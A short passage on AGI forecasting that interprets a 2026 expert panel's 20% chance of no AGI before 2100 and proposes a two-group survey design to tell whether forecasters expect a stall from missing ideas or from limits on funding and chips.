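The panel's median expert left a 20% chance that AGI would not be recognised before 2100, which is the closest thing to an estimate of a stall. But that 20% could include a nuclear war, a worldwide ban, a chip shortage or disagreement about whether a system counts as AGI, as well as a failure to find the necessary ideas. The 2026 panel also considered which factors would enable or block AGI, which is more relevant to the causes of a stall than a question about dates.

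A survey could ask about the causes more directly by giving two groups of forecasters different assumptions about spending. The first group would estimate how likely it is that AI still can't do nearly all skilled intellectual work in 2060 if spending on AI research keeps growing until then and no government stops it. The second group would answer the same question assuming that spending stays at today's level. If both groups gave similar answers, forecasters would be worried mainly about missing ideas. If the second group thought failure much more likely, they would be worried mainly about money and chips.
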